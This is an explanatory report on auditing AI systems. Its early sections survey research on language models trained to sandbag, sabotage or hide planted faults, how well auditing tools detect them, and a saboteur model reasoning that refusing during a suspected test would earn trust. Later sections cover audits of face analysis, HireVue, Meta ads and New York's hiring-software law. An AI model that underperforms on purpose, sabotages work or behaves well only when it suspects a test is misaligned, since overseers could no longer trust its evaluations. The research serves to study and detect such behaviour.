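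Taylor and colleagues found it easier to remove sandbagging than to detect it. Training on one worked answer restored full performance in both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved honest models as well, so a jump in scores did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do may not need that proof, and can train the model on a few examples before measuring it. Taylor and colleagues caution that real sandbagging may be harder to remove than the password kind. With one blue team and ten models, including those in the practice round, they do not estimate a general detection rate.

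### Detection rates by tool and access

AuditBench allows firmer comparisons. It contains 56 models, made by planting each of 14 faults in four ways. The faults include flattering users, inventing citations and subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. An AI agent investigates each model 16 times with each set of tools. It makes ten guesses about the fault at the end of each run, and the run succeeds if any guess is right.

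| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Access | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Records from Petri, an automated tester that holds many probing conversations | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Many answers whose opening words the auditor supplied | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Many examples of the model writing the user's next message | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Many continuations of raw text, outside the chat format | Black-box | 58.0% |
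| Internal adjustments meant to make the model more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

The three best tools require more control over the model than a chat window gives, but they don't require access to its internals. In each, a second AI model writes a wide range of prompts and collects the results. When the auditing agent had to do this itself, the same techniques worked no better than plain chat, partly because the agent underused them. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it.

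One planted fault shows why such techniques can work. The model gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. An agent that just chatted with the model rarely claimed to work at Anthropic. When the model had to write the user's side of the conversation, it produced users who said they worked there, and the agent then tested how the model treated such users. On one version of the model, this raised the success rate to 15 out of 16 runs.

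Tools that look inside the model did less well, which counts against the theoretical case for deeper access. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives 44% for the best of the earlier white-box tools. Some of the shortfall was due to the auditor, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. One such tool correctly pointed to competitive programming in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A stronger model might make better use of the same clues. The results also depend on the type of fault. AuditBench's faults show up in conversation if the auditor finds the right topic, while Cedar's answers looked honest however long the blue team studied them.

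How researchers planted a fault affected the results about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged across tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned the fault from documents, and in 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned it from sample conversations and had stronger training against confessing. On the hardest group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The text-completion tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the easiest group, so an auditor who tried it only on those models would have greatly overestimated it.

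Shenoy and colleagues made hundreds of models with known faults and used them to train a small add-on that makes a model describe its own behaviour. Agents with the add-on succeeded in 59% of AuditBench runs. Shenoy and colleagues compare this with 53% for the next-best tool, but AuditBench's own results put text completion at 58%, so the lead may be very small. On a copy of the model with the hidden motive, the add-on revealed 16 of the 52 biases, compared with 2 without it, but it never revealed the motive.

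### False alarms

These success rates don't account for wrong accusations. Every model in AuditBench has a planted fault, and an agent that names it correctly may also have made nine wrong guesses. Suppose that in a real audit, 50 of 1,000 models have a certain fault, and an auditor catches 58% of those but also accuses 20% of the models without it. The auditor would make 29 correct accusations and 190 false ones, so only about 13% of the accusations would be right.

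Several methods raise many false alarms. Shenoy and colleagues say their add-on often makes models report faults they do not have, typically ones from the add-on's training examples. When they tried it on the UK institute's two sandbagging models, 33.0% of the answers described some kind of deliberate underperformance, as did 15.8% of the answers from comparable models that were not sandbagging. The difference is a useful signal across many answers, but any single answer is weak evidence. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor read answers from models that had been instructed not to deny having a goal. The auditor rarely concluded that a fault-free model had nothing to hide.

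An AI auditor may also pass on suspicions from people or other machines without checking them. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) tested an AI auditor that reviewed work passed along a chain of AI agents. The auditor blamed somebody in 62.6% of cases where nothing was wrong but an agent had raised a false alarm, compared with only 40.4% of cases where the work was defective. Checking agents' work is a different task from auditing a model, but the same weakness would be serious in an audit where one AI system summarises what others have found.

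Pairing a person with an AI auditor has worked better, at least on an easy case. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations, and an Anthropic researcher then had two hours to review the results. The researcher classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of sabotage at more than 97% for each saboteur and less than 50% for each benign model.

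The automated auditor's overall scores and report exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but these got lost in its summary of thousands of transcripts, many of which showed lesser misbehaviour. The researcher found these conversations by reading the ones with the worst scores. Treutlein and colleagues stress that they had not trained the saboteurs to hide from auditors, and that models that made only plausible-looking mistakes would be much harder to catch.

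AI assistance also helped auditors in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), where they tried to make a generative AI system fail. It raised the average share of attempts that succeeded from 4.0% to 14.2%, but 35 of the 71 auditors never succeeded, with or without it.

### Whether planted faults are easier to find than natural ones

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones because planting them leaves traces in the model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models with planted behaviours and found that narrow training changes a model's internal signals in ways that researchers can read. A tool that does well in an auditing game may therefore be detecting the recent training rather than the fault. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that faults which emerge from ordinary training may be more diffuse. Natural faults may also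 be unlike any that researchers have thought to plant.

On the other hand, faults that arise by accident are not designed to defeat auditors. The UK red team built Cedar to get past the methods it expected the blue team to use, and trained it to underperform without first reasoning about doing so. Taylor and colleagues think this fairly represents a dishonest developer, but that a model that learned to sandbag without its developer intending it might write out its plan where an auditor could read it. Such a model might also adapt to the auditor's attempts, which would make it harder to catch.

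Detection rates from games therefore do not carry over to real models, where the rate could be higher or lower. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites research in which findings about a model's internals depended strongly and unpredictably on how researchers had planted the fault, and proposes ways to make planted faults look more natural. For now, the UK contest is a reasonable warning to anyone auditing a developer with something to hide. There is much less evidence about whether auditors can find accidental faults. Anthropic's automated auditors have found odd behaviour in Claude that nobody planted, but there is no way to know how much they missed without a full list of such behaviour to check against.

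In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) partly made up for the lack of an answer key by using natural faults that other researchers had already documented. One model, Qwen3.6, sometimes claims to have run computer code when it has not, but only in response to unusual prompts that took a large search to find. The same search found no prompts that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs.

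Kane and colleagues trained the model briefly on blatant examples of each behaviour, allowing only a small share of the trainable parameters to change. They expected a model to learn a behaviour more easily if it already had that behaviour in hidden form. With 5% of the parameters free to change, the model learned to fake code runs 64% as strongly as it did under unrestricted training, and it did not learn the other two. The method also distinguished five models with planted faults from fault-free versions, after ten prompting techniques had failed to do so.

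An auditor can use this method without knowing what triggers the fault, which is often the hardest thing to find out. But they have to suspect the fault, because they need examples of it to train on, and they need permission to retrain the model. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

### What a clean result is worth if the model recognises the test

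Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues report in *EvalDetectBench* (2026) that recent models can often tell a test from real use. This makes a clean result less informative, because it may show only how the model behaves when it recognises a test. A bad result remains useful evidence, since the model misbehaved even if it recognised the test.

In the earlier medical chatbot example, 3,000 clean answers put the failure rate below about one in 1,000. If the chatbot recognised 2,400 of the questions as tests and fails less often when it does, only the other 600 are evidence about ordinary use, and the upper bound rises to one in 200. If it recognised all 3,000, the tests set no upper bound on its failure rate in ordinary use.

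One of the saboteur models that Treutlein and colleagues trained refused when an employee in a simulated exchange pressed it to release another AI model without authorisation. In its written reasoning, it mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and noted that, if the scenario was a test, refusing might earn it trust for later. An auditor who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good behaviour.

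Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a tool that can detect signs that a model suspects a test, even when the model doesn't mention it. They found fewer of these signs when they made test questions more realistic. They consider the measure good for comparing tests, but not for estimating how likely a model thinks it is that it is being tested. An auditor could therefore use it to choose the more convincing of two tests, but not to work out how many of the 3,000 clean answers still count as evidence.

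## What companies changed after their systems were audited

Auditing games end when the auditor identifies the fault, so they don't show whether a company would fix it. Finding that out requires retesting the product in the same way, and ideally testing similar products that nobody had audited. The best-documented attempt is a study of face-analysis software from 2017 and 2018. The products are old, but the study's design is still instructive.

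### Gender Shades and the re-test

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) tested products that guess a person's sex from a photograph of their face. The products came from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, a Chinese company whose product is called Face++. The study used photographs of politicians, of whom 44.6% were women and 46.4% had darker skin. Quartz reported that darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the images in one test set commonly used in the industry.

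The products' overall accuracy was between 87.9% and 93.7%, according to AI News, but it varied widely by skin tone and gender. The Urban News' *Addressing Gender and Racial Bias in Facial Recognition Technology* gives an accuracy of about 99% for lighter-skinned men and between just over 65% and 79.2% for darker-skinned women.

Buolamwini and Gebru followed a procedure similar to the one security researchers use to disclose software flaws. In December 2017 they sent each company the results with the companies' names removed, and in February 2018 they published them with the names. IBM released a new version of its product 66 days after the private notice, and the other two companies did so after about six months. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) ran the same photographs through the new versions in August 2018. It also tested products from Amazon and from Kairos, a small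 face-recognition company, neither of which was in the first audit.

| Product | Error on darker-skinned women, May 2017 | The same, August 2018 | Gap between best- and worst-served groups, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 16.7 points |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 3.6 points |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 1.5 points |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.37% | 31.37 points |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.50% | 22.50 points |

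Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Overall error rates also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 points, so the companies did not close the gap by getting worse at recognising men. Both tests used the same photographs, so luck in the choice of faces can't explain changes this large.

The companies might have tuned their products to the test instead of improving them in general. Buolamwini and Gebru had not given anyone the photographs, but they had published enough detail for a company to assemble a similar set. IBM did so and reported an error rate of 3.46% on darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the rate Raji and Buolamwini measured. IBM had counted only answers to which its product assigned at least 99% confidence. A company that re-tests its own product can choose such rules, which is a good reason to have an outsider do the re-test.

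### How much of the improvement the audit caused

Buolamwini and Gebru chose the three companies mainly for their market position and features, not for bad scores, so there is no particular reason to expect that the scores would have improved by themselves on a second test. A more serious possibility is that the companies were already fixing the problem. IBM said in a statement quoted by Quartz that it had been working on its accuracy for nine months, which would mean it started in about May 2017, well before anyone sent it the results. A company under criticism has an obvious motive to say this, but 66 days is a short time to rebuild a product, so I would not credit the audit with all of IBM's improvement.

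Amazon and Kairos, which had not been audited earlier, offer a rough check on whether the whole industry was improving at the same pace. The average error on darker-skinned women across the three audited products fell from about 30% to 7.5% by August 2018, when Amazon and Kairos averaged 27%. Raji and Buolamwini tested those two only once and say they cannot tell how fast they had been improving. But to have improved as much as the audited companies, Amazon and Kairos would have had to start at about 50%, which is no better than chance. That seems unlikely, so the audited companies probably did improve faster.

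The evidence that the audit caused their faster improvement is weaker. Raji and Buolamwini chose Amazon as a comparison because police were using its product, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to *Gender Shades*. Kairos therefore knew about the problem, and if it had already started on a fix, the comparison understates the audit's effect. On the other hand, the audited companies may have differed from Amazon and Kairos in ways that would have made them improve faster even without the audit. Three audited companies and two comparison companies are too few to average out such differences.

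### Fixes for the task that the auditors tested

Amazon soon became a second test of the same idea, because *Actionable Auditing* had named it too. In October 2019, Raji, Gebru and colleagues tested products from Microsoft, Amazon and a company that earlier audits had not covered, Clarifai, on photographs of 80 celebrities for *Saving Face* (2020). They measured accuracy on five tasks for lighter- and darker-skinned men and women. The table gives the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best- and worst-served of these four groups.

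| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing sex | 0.25 | 0.50 | 19.10 |
| Guessing age, to within eight years | 29.47 | 29.10 | 11.21 |
| Detecting a smile | 8.02 | 9.75 | 3.00 |
| Naming the celebrity | 3.90 | 6.71 | 10.50 |
| Finding the face in the picture | 4.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Fourteen months earlier, Amazon's gap on guessing sex had been 31 points. The two tests used different photographs, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but Clarifai's gap of 19 points suggests that the celebrities were not just easy to classify. Amazon had been in the comparison group, and its gap nearly disappeared after critics named it. That change is perhaps better evidence for the effect of a public audit than the original comparison.

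Microsoft's and Amazon's systems both judged age least accurately for darker-skinned women, the same group for whom the companies had just reduced errors on the audited task. Raji and colleagues suggest that public audits may push companies to fix only the tasks that the auditors tested.

This is plausible, but the data aren't quite enough to establish it. Nobody had measured the age gap before the audits, so it may have been larger then. Age was also the hardest task for all three products, and the companies had small gaps on some tasks that the earlier audits never covered, such as finding the face. The sample was small too, with 20 people in each group and 20 photographs of each person. If a product misjudges one woman's age, it will probably do so in most of her pictures. Still, a thorough repair seems unlikely to leave a gap of 29 points on one task and less than one point on another.

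A narrow fix can also miss the uses that matter most. Police mostly want software to match faces, not guess sex. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition algorithms in 2019, it found that false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Raji and colleagues add that guessing people's sex can harm transgender people even when the product is accurate on average, so an audit that makes the product more accurate may also make the task seem more acceptable than it is.

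To improve its results after the audit, IBM assembled a more varied collection of faces from photographs posted on the website Flickr. The photographs' licences allowed reuse, but neither the photographers nor the people pictured had agreed to the photographs being used for face recognition.

The largest change came in June 2020, after protests in the United States against racism in policing. IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until there was a federal law. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, report that many organisations cited the *Gender Shades* audit when they adopted such moratoriums. The audit gave them an argument for acting, but it had been public for more than two years, and the protests seem to have determined when the companies acted.

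### An audit that the auditee paid for

Buolamwini and her co-authors did not need permission to test these products or publish the results. HireVue, a hiring-software company, hired its own auditor, a consultancy called ORCAA. In a press release of January 12, 2021, HireVue (2021) quoted ORCAA's conclusion that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers only HireVue's ready-made assessments for early-career and campus hires. HireVue's press release mentioned this limit but called the assessments a "representative use case", so a reader could easily assume the result applied to everything HireVue sold.

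The audit's method was also limited. According to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), ORCAA interviewed HireVue's employees, customers, job candidates and fairness experts, and identified concerns for the company to address, but did not examine the software's code or training data. Interviews are a sensible way to find out whom a system might harm and how, but they cannot show whether it scores two groups of applicants differently, which most people would expect a bias audit to test.

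HireVue told The Markup that it had not restricted ORCAA's access and that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use, but Birhane and colleagues say HireVue defined the scope. O'Neil, ORCAA's founder, said she could not comment on the audit, so outsiders have no good way to settle the disagreement. HireVue also defended itself by saying it had made the report public, although readers first had to accept a nondisclosure agreement.

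HireVue did make one important change, but not because of the audit. According to the same press release, it stopped analysing candidates' faces in new assessments early in 2020, before ORCAA's report of December 2020. HireVue said the decision was independent of the audit and that analysing candidates' words now worked well enough on its own. Outside pressure is a likelier cause. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, had complained to the Federal Trade Commission in 2019, and EPIC (2021) pointed out that the change followed its complaint. In a news story reproduced by the AI Incident Database, HireVue's chief executive acknowledged that public outcry had been a factor. He said the feature added some value, "but it wasn't worth the concern".

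Fortune (2021) reported that the audit gave HireVue mostly good marks. ORCAA's report describes steps HireVue was taking in response to the findings, some of which may have helped applicants. But the case includes no figures comparable to the error rates before and after *Gender Shades*, so it can't show whether the audit made the software fairer.

### A change that a court required

Meta's advertising system is a firmer test, because a court settlement required the company to change it and outsiders later measured the result. Advertisers on Facebook choose who is eligible to see an ad, and Meta's algorithms then determine which of those people see it. Journalists, civil rights auditors and academics had shown that this second step could favour one race or sex even when the advertiser had not asked for that.

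After a first settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance in 2019, researchers tested the audience-selection tool that Meta offered under that settlement and found that it was still biased. The US government sued in 2022. According to the Justice Department's summary of the case, Meta then settled, stopped using the tool for housing advertisements, agreed to build a system to reduce disparities, and paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum. The fine was trivial for a company of Meta's size, so the settlement's force came from court supervision, which the Justice Department said would last until June 27, 2026.

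The new system compares a group's share of all the advertising recently shown to the eligible audience with its share of the views of a particular advertisement. If men account for 50% of all the advertising views but 40% of the views of that advertisement, the variance is 10%, meaning that a tenth of the advertisement's views would have to move from women to men for the shares to match. The system then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for particular users to reduce the variance. Among advertisements with at least 1,000 views, Meta had to keep the variance to 10% or less for 91.7% of them by sex and 81.0% by estimated race.

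Meta paid Guidehouse, a consultancy it had proposed and the Justice Department had accepted, to check whether Meta met these targets. Guidehouse recalculated the variance from summary figures that Meta supplied, but it had no access to Meta's internal data and ran no advertisements of its own. It could therefore catch errors in Meta's arithmetic more easily than errors in the figures.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system using only the tools that any advertiser has. They ran 36 pairs of advertisements. The two in each pair were identical, except that one was labelled as housing, which switches the system on. The advertisements were for things like golf, a hair product and university courses, because Meta requires the label on real housing advertisements. Each advertisement ran for a day with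 a budget of $20.

The system worked according to the settlement's measure. In all 18 pairs that tested race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. The system had less to correct for sex, because 15 of 18 advertisements already had a variance below 5% without it.

The method makes the system look slightly better than it is. Outsiders cannot see the share that Meta aims for, so Imana and colleagues estimated it by averaging the results with the system switched on, and those results are naturally close to their own average. The raw figures do not have this problem. Black users made up 60% to 65% of the audience for the hair advertisement without the label, and 43% to 44% with it.

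With Meta's system on, however, the same budget reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12.02% more. In four of six comparisons for the hair advertisement, both groups saw it less often than before. For a housing advertisement, the same result would make exposure more equal partly because fewer people of any race heard about the home. Imana and colleagues also tried splitting the advertiser's budget, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system did, so the lower reach and higher cost do not seem unavoidable.

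Imana and colleagues also show how Meta could meet the targets without doing much good. The settlement counts views rather than people, so showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal. It also gives equal weight to every advertisement above the minimum size and lets 19% of them miss the 10% target for race, yet in a sample of political advertisements, the largest 19% received 78.9% of all views. They do not claim that Meta exploited either gap, but Guidehouse's check of the targets would not have revealed it if Meta had.

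Meta had voluntarily extended the system to advertisements for jobs and credit. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair advertisement as one of these, Black users still made up 55% to 60% of its audience, much closer to the result without the system. This evidence is limited because it comes from one advertisement, repeated three times under each label. But it fits the simplest explanation, which is that Meta did more where a court could enforce a numerical target.

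### How typical these cases are

These cases are famous partly because changes followed the audits, so a collection of ordinary audits would be more informative. Birhane and colleagues come closest to providing one. They reviewed 341 academic studies, as well as audits by journalists, campaign groups, law firms, consultancies and government bodies. They judged that journalists' audits had the greatest impact, often by prompting lawsuits or action from regulators, and that campaign groups also did well. The effect of most academic audits was unclear. Only 14% of the abstracts of academic studies of products, models and algorithms mentioned accountability, and few of the studies demanded a specific change.

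According to Birhane and colleagues, an audit's target, goals, scope and publicity matter more than its timing or the type of auditor. An audit has more effect if it names a company and asks for something specific. *Gender Shades* did both, and because it named three competitors at once, each could see that the others might fix the problem first. Critics said ORCAA's audit of HireVue was too general to support a specific demand.

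This ranking of auditors is tentative. Outside academia, Birhane and colleagues looked at only a handful of prominent organisations in each category, including two newsrooms, and counted many kinds of impact, such as media coverage. Newsrooms publicise their successes, but consultancies often work under confidentiality agreements, so the consultancies may have had little effect, or their effect may never have been made public.

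Johnson and colleagues studied a more drastic response, abandoning a system altogether. They followed 40 campaigns against algorithms, 24 of which had succeeded. They describe large audits as highly effective, but audits were rarely the only pressure on an organisation. Oregon's human services department stopped using software to screen child-welfare calls two weeks after a critical Associated Press story, which had also led a US senator to ask questions. Arkansas stopped using an algorithm that had cut disabled people's hours of home care only after three years and a court ruling.

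Consumer products were withdrawn faster than systems that governments used on people who might not know about them, because users of a consumer product can see a fault and complain. Stand-alone products such as chatbots were also easier to drop than software built into an agency's routine, because the agency then has to find another way to make the decisions. When Arkansas lost in court, officials had to quickly set up a new process.

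Abandoning a system does not necessarily undo the damage it caused. Johnson and colleagues found that most organisations did not revisit the decisions their algorithms had already made. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people who had sued, but hundreds of others whose care it had cut received nothing. A vendor can also keep selling the product elsewhere. After Los Angeles police dropped PredPol, software that predicts where crimes will happen, the company changed its name and carried on. Sometimes it is better to repair a system than to abandon it. After independent researchers found flaws in Epic's hospital model for predicting sepsis, the company rebuilt it with different inputs and a different target.

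The figure of 24 out of 40 is very weak evidence of how often such campaigns succeed. Johnson and colleagues chose cases partly because they had enough public documentation, and an audit that nobody noticed leaves hardly any. For example, if 20 of 100 audits led to a fix, and all 20 became well known but only 20 of the 80 failures did, a study of the well-known cases would find a success rate of 50%, when the true rate was 20%.

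Selection begins before publication, because some audits never take place. O'Neil told The Markup that companies most often turn her down because their lawyers fear losing "plausible deniability" if an audit finds a problem the company can't fix. Companies that do hire an auditor may therefore be those that expect to pass. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded another auditing company, said she had declined work when clients demanded to review the audit before its public release. Auditors who are less scrupulous or have fewer other clients may accept such terms.

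A company may also fix a fault that a confidential audit found and never mention it, since announcing the repair would reveal that the product had been faulty. The published record therefore leaves out some successful audits and some unsuccessful ones, and nobody knows which are left out more often. A law requiring every company in an industry to commission an audit and publish the result would bring in the companies that now decline and give researchers a more representative sample.

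## How New York City's mandatory audits of hiring software have worked

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require employers to have their hiring software audited and to publish the results, whether good or bad. It began enforcing the law, Local Law 144, on July 5, 2023. The law has led to surprisingly few audits, and some of them used data that could not have revealed bias.

### What the law requires

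The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) applies to employers and employment agencies that use software to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city, including remote jobs attached to a New York office. It places no duty on the companies that make the software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, adopted detailed rules for it in April 2023.

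The law covers software only if it produces a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation, that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the rules, this means that the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The same software is therefore covered if an employer gives its score 60% of the weight, but not if the employer weighs the score and a recruiter's opinion equally. Software that looks for people who have not yet applied for a specific job is also exempt.

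Every year, an independent auditor must calculate the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, for each of seven racial and ethnic groups, and for each combination of the two. The audit need not cover age or disability. Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them, and for these the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median in place of the selection rate. The auditor may omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

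The employer must then post a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the rates and ratios for each group, and the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown. It must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before it uses the software on them. Applicants can ask for a different selection method, but the employer does not have to provide one.

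An auditor is independent if they had no part in developing, distributing or using the software, do not work for the employer or vendor, and have no financial interest in either. The city does not approve or register auditors, so employers and vendors choose their own. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of using an unaudited tool is a separate violation, so an employer that used one all year could owe nearly $550,000.

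The law sets no pass mark. The agency's guidance says that employers do not have to take any specific action after a bad result, although the ordinary laws against discrimination still apply. The rules include an example audit of software that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which 75% of Hispanic men but only 25% of Asian women score above the median, giving Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer that published this result would comply with Local Law 144.

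Readers usually judge these ratios by the four-fifths rule, from federal guidelines issued in 1978. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues note in *Auditing the Audits* (2025) that federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring method disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. An employer may have a lawful justification for a ratio below 0.8, or may be discriminating even if the ratio is higher.

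The four-fifths rule can also give odd results when a tool selects most applicants. If software passes 98% of men and 80% of women, the impact ratio is 0.82, which is above the rule's 0.8 threshold, even though the software rejects women ten times as often as men.

### How many employers published an audit

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices in the autumn of 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, about as long as a determined applicant might. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

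Employers in this 95% were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have given it too little weight for the law to apply. An employer could also have emailed its notices, posted its audit where the students did not find it, or ignored the law. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart, because each employer decides whether its software is covered and nobody outside can formally challenge the decision. Researchers can therefore count the employers that visibly comply but not the ones that violate the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

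The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops, restaurants or warehouses, where automated screening may be more or less common.

A longer search also found few audits. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024, and found them for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. They contrast this with an industry estimate that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The comparison overstates how many audits are missing, because some of that software does not score applicants and some of the companies may not hire in New York. Still, it seems unlikely that only 2% of these companies use software the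 law was meant to cover.

Auditors mostly blame the definition. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 auditors and other practitioners between July and December 2023, and on the 46 public comments on the last draft of the rules. One interviewee said that the definition "creates huge loopholes", and those who had followed the drafting said that software vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken it. In the comments, campaign groups often asked the city to remove the words "substantially assist", because employers could use them to exempt themselves, but the city kept the words, as industry had asked.

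### Why the missing audits may be the worse ones

Almost all the results that employers published in the first months looked good. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. But auditors told Groves and colleagues that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market would score below 0.8. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although the employer may have stopped using the software in New York.

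Employers have a good reason to hide a bad result. A federal regulator or a rejected applicant's lawyer could use a low ratio on a public website as evidence, while an employer that posts nothing risks only a city fine. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may therefore advise their clients to break the city's law. This advice would make sense only if the city rarely imposed the fine, because a year of violations could cost more than the $365,000 a company paid in the federal settlement over hiring software that Wright and colleagues cite.

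Another, innocent explanation is that employers that comply may also choose their software more carefully. The published ratios would then be accurate for those employers but still a poor guide to the rest of the market.

### What the published audits measured

Gerchick and colleagues collected 44 reports covering 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. In 53% of these audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. The gap between this and the earlier figure of nine in 386 is smaller than it seems, because an audit can contain more than 20 ratios and is counted if even one is low. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone.

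Some audits did not measure the software's real effects. The rules require data from actual use, but allow "test data" when there is too little real data. Of the 44 reports, 75% used real data, 16% used test data, and 9% were unclear about which they used. One auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores have no connection with race or sex, so such an audit will find little bias however biased the software is. In another case, the test data gave every group the same selection rate.

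Real data can also mislead, because the rules let employers rely on an audit that pools data from many users of the same software. Suppose nine employers each select 100 of 200 men and 95 of 200 women, and a tenth selects 100 of 200 men and 50 of 200 women. The tenth employer's impact ratio is 0.50, but the pooled ratio is 0.91, and it may post the pooled ratio as its own audit result. Gerchick and colleagues found what looked like the same results in reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on software made by HireVue. This may well be legal, but an applicant to one of these companies cannot tell how much of the data came from that company.

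For software that scores applicants, the median is often the wrong place to measure disparities. If 400 men and 400 women apply, and exactly half of each group scores above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 80 applicants, and 60 of them are men, the selection rates are 15% for men and 5% for women, a ratio of 0.33. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report disparities across the whole range of scores, including at the cut-offs employers use.

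### Applicants whose sex or race is unknown

Many applicants do not state their sex or race, and the city does not allow auditors to infer it. Auditors leave these people out of the calculation and report only how many there were. Of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 83% left out some applicants for this reason, and in several, the applicants left out far outnumbered those included.

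If the software selects 200 of 400 men, 180 of 400 women, and 40 of 200 applicants whose sex is unknown, the published impact ratio for women is 0.90. With complete records, the ratio would also depend on how many of those 200 applicants were men and women, and how many of each were selected.

| The 200 unknown applicants | Men's selection rate | Women's selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
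| Left out, as in the published audit | 200/400 = 50% | 180/400 = 45% | 0.90 for women |
| Half men, half women, with 20 selected from each | 220/500 = 44% | 200/500 = 40% | 0.91 for women |
| All women | 200/400 = 50% | 220/600 = 37% | 0.73 for women |
| All men | 240/600 = 40% | 180/400 = 45% | 0.89 for men |

If all 200 were women, the ratio would fall below four-fifths. That is unlikely, but the 200 are clearly not typical, since the software selected only 20% of them and 47.5% of everyone else. Readers of a real audit would not normally know this, because the rules require employers to publish the number of unknown applicants but not how many of them the software selected. Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to publish that figure too.

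Gerchick and colleagues also calculated how low the published ratios could go. For each group in turn, they assumed that all the applicants whose group was unknown belonged to it and that the software had rejected every one of them. In the example, the software would then have selected 180 of 600 women, giving a ratio of 0.60. On this assumption, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the assumption is unrealistic. If the applicants whose group was unknown had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure would drop to 28%.

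Both figures include ratios that were already below 0.8 when the employer published them, so missing records do not fully account for either. The figures are also limits on what could be true, not estimates of how often the software discriminates. Still, they mean that a published ratio of 0.90 is much less reassuring than it appears. For very small groups, such as Native Hawaiians, a few missing records can make the ratio meaningless.

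Groves and colleagues heard that some auditors had inferred applicants' race and sex from their names, despite the city's ban. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half of its applicants were women, because about half of Americans are. Other clients argued that they could not be biased because they did not collect demographic data.

### Auditors' independence and conclusions

The auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed disagreed about what independence requires. Some thought an auditor should only test and report. Others advised clients on how to improve their results, and one said working closely with clients on their data improved the audit. Another department of the employer did some early audits, on the theory that this made the auditor independent, although the rules exclude anyone who works for the employer.

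Vendors often held the data auditors needed and were reluctant to release it. The law did not require them to cooperate, and their contracts sometimes barred customers from sharing the data. Auditors also had a lot of freedom to choose which records to use. One said an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

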